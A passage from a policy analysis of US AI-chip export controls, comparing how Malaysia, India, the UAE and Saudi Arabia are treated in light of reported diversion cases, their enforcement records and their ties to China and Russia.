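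Customs data from Malaysia and Indonesia indicate that Megaspeed imported about 136,000 Nvidia chips by November 2025, for at least $4.6 billion. That number of chips is close to the median estimate of how many were smuggled to China in 2024. Importing them wasn't itself a crime, and Nvidia earlier defended the company as legitimate, according to Tom's Hardware. Nvidia stopped selling to it in June 2025, and the US Justice Department is now leading a criminal investigation (Evertiq's *US confirms criminal export control investigation into Megaspeed*, 2026).

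AsiaOne's *Malaysia probes possible chip re-exports by S'pore-based Megaspeed's subsidiary SpeedMatrix* (2026) reports that in November 2026 Malaysia's trade ministry was still investigating whether Megaspeed's local unit, SpeedMatrix, had sent any of its chips abroad. The ministry said it had never cleared either company.

### Records Malaysia doesn't have

The export permit covers chips that leave the country. It gives officials no list of who brought chips in or who rents them. On 1 December the trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said Malaysia was struggling to enforce the November rule because it lacked proper records on chip customers. CNA's *Malaysia asks US for names of firms importing advanced Nvidia chips* (2026) reports that he asked Washington for the names.

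This admission is probably the most useful evidence about Malaysia. A government hiding diversion probably wouldn't ask for a list of importers, so the request suggests reasonable intentions. The admission also means that American officials can't rely on Malaysia to find a suspicious tenant. Johari had said two weeks earlier that he would notify 117 approved data centre projects once Washington formally explained its requirements (Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports*, 2026). That leaves operators with large Chinese customers little time before the February deadline.

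The United States has plenty of leverage over Malaysia. Bankers said in mid-November that about half of the financing deals for planned Malaysian data centres had stalled (Teoh, *Malaysia says it is working with S’pore, US to curb chip smuggling*, 2026). By 6 December Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim had told two ministers to assess the damage from US chip restrictions, with tens of thousands of jobs possibly affected (The Straits Times, *Malaysian PM Anwar wants ministers to assess impact of US chip restrictions*, 2026). But this pressure hurts honest operators as well as careless ones. Washington would get more from its leverage by offering easier licences to any operator that hands over a complete customer list.

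### India's Russian weapons

The United States once put a single Cray supercomputer in Delhi under guard, but American companies now plan large data centres in India. Google has announced investments there of about $15 billion and Microsoft about $17.5 billion, and private Indian groups such as Reliance and Tata are also building data centres. The Indian government has legal powers to demand data from all these companies, but it doesn't own them.

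Russia supplied 36 percent of India's imported arms between 2020 and 2024, according to SIPRI, down from 72 percent a decade earlier. In 2018 India agreed to buy the S-400, the same Russian air defense system that got Turkey excluded from the F-35 program, for more than $5 billion. The United States sanctioned Turkey over its purchase but has never sanctioned India, whose help it wanted against China. India had no F-35s that the S-400's radars could collect data on, which justifies treating it differently over the aircraft but doesn't explain the sanctions, since they apply whether or not a buyer has F-35s.

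India has strong reasons not to help China. Twenty Indian soldiers died in a border clash with Chinese troops in 2020, after which India banned TikTok and kept Huawei out of its 5G networks. Relations have improved since, and direct flights resumed in 2025, but India still seems very unlikely to give American technology to China deliberately. Officials therefore have to assess the risk of India leaking technology to Russia separately from the risk of it leaking to China.

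### The servers sent to Russia

In October 2024 Bloomberg reported that Shreya Life Sciences, a Mumbai pharmaceutical company, had exported 1,111 advanced Dell servers to Russia between April and August that year, for about $300 million. Each server of this model holds eight AI processors when full, so the shipments could have contained almost 8,900. The report relied on trade records, which listed the server model but didn't show what was inside each one. The records also suggested that the servers had reached India from Malaysia.

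Later that month the US Treasury sanctioned Shreya in a round of measures against 19 Indian companies and individuals. India's foreign ministry replied that, as it understood the matter, the transactions hadn't broken Indian law.

That reply points to a weakness that can be easy to miss because India's formal record is good. India enforces the lists of the export control groups it has joined, but it doesn't treat American sanctions on Russia as binding, so an Indian trader may break American rules without breaking any that India enforces. Malaysia has gone further than India on this point by requiring permits for American chips.

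The reported exports to Russia were about as large as the alleged Earthmade scheme. BIS nevertheless kept India in A:5 and left it off its November list of diversion risks. One case from two years ago may not amount to a pattern, but BIS hasn't published the measure of risk it used.

### India and Pax Silica

India's standing in Washington has changed faster than its security practices could have. In January 2025 the AI Diffusion Rule put India in the middle tier. That August Trump raised tariffs on Indian goods to 50 percent, half of which was a penalty for buying Russian oil. In December the State Department launched Pax Silica, its coalition on AI supply chains, without India.

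Relations improved in February 2026, when the United States and India announced a trade deal that cut the US tariff on Indian goods to 18 percent and included plans to trade more AI processors. On 20 February, India signed the Pax Silica declaration at an AI summit in New Delhi. India had stayed in Country Group A:5 throughout, so its companies could import chips just as freely before Trump went from punishing India to praising it.

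Membership in Pax Silica is a poor guide to the risk of leakage. Singapore was among the first to sign, and eleven months later BIS put it on the list of diversion risks.

### The four countries compared

| | UAE | Saudi Arabia | Malaysia | India |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political system | Monarchy | Monarchy | Elected government | Elected government |
| What is hosted | Large American-run sites and G42's own chips | Humain's chips, partly for American customers | Many commercial sites, some for Chinese customers | American cloud sites and private Indian ones |
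| Who could compel the operator | The state, easily at G42 | The state, easily at Humain | The state by law; China through owners or tenants | The state by law |
| Ties to a rival | Past Huawei systems; alleged missile technology transfer | Chinese missiles and AI investments | Chinese trade, telecoms and tenants | Russian arms; hostile history with China |
| Enforcement so far | Praised by BIS without figures | Little public evidence | Seizures, but no proper customer records | Member of three control groups; reported exports to Russia |
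| Will alignment last | Closer since the Iran war | Depends heavily on one man | Hedging likely to continue | Close to Washington against China, independent on Russia |
| Conditions and leverage | April deadline for G42; monitoring | Licence for each export | Licences for local operators; heavy reliance on investment | Few conditions on chip imports |
| Can a leading local company import AI chips without a licence? | Yes, G42 until April 2027 | No | No | Yes |

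Political system doesn't explain the last row. One monarchy and one democracy get the easier treatment, and one of each gets the harder.

Ties to a rival don't explain Washington's decisions any better. India buys far more Russian weapons than Malaysia does, and of the four countries, the UAE faces the most serious allegation involving China. Washington seems to tolerate such ties when it wants something else from the country.

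Enforcement could explain how Malaysia has been treated, since prosecutors have described large smuggling routes and officials admit they lack records. It explains the other countries' treatment poorly, because BIS promoted the UAE without publishing any enforcement figures and India kept its status after the reported exports to Russia. Malaysia's bad record may also partly reflect how closely American investigators have watched Southeast Asia.

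A country's usefulness to Washington comes closest to explaining how Washington treats it. India helps to balance China, and the UAE helped in a war. But Saudi Arabia promised almost $1 trillion and still needs licences, and Malaysia also fits poorly, because it assembles and tests a large share of the world's chips. One could make the explanation fit by deciding afterwards that Emirati help counted for more than Saudi money, but with that kind of adjustment it would fit any outcome.

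Four cases chosen because they are interesting can't establish a rule. A country feature that has nothing to do with American decisions, and has a 50 percent chance of being present in each country, would still match the last row of the table perfectly one time in sixteen. Someone who tried ten unrelated features would have about a 48 percent chance of finding at least one perfect match (1 − (15/16)^10).

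A fair test would include every country that BIS has sorted, including uncontroversial ones. Researchers would have to score each country's ties, enforcement and usefulness before looking at how Washington treated it. Enforcement would be the hardest to score, because Malaysia's government is probably not the only one that doesn't know who rents the chips in its country.
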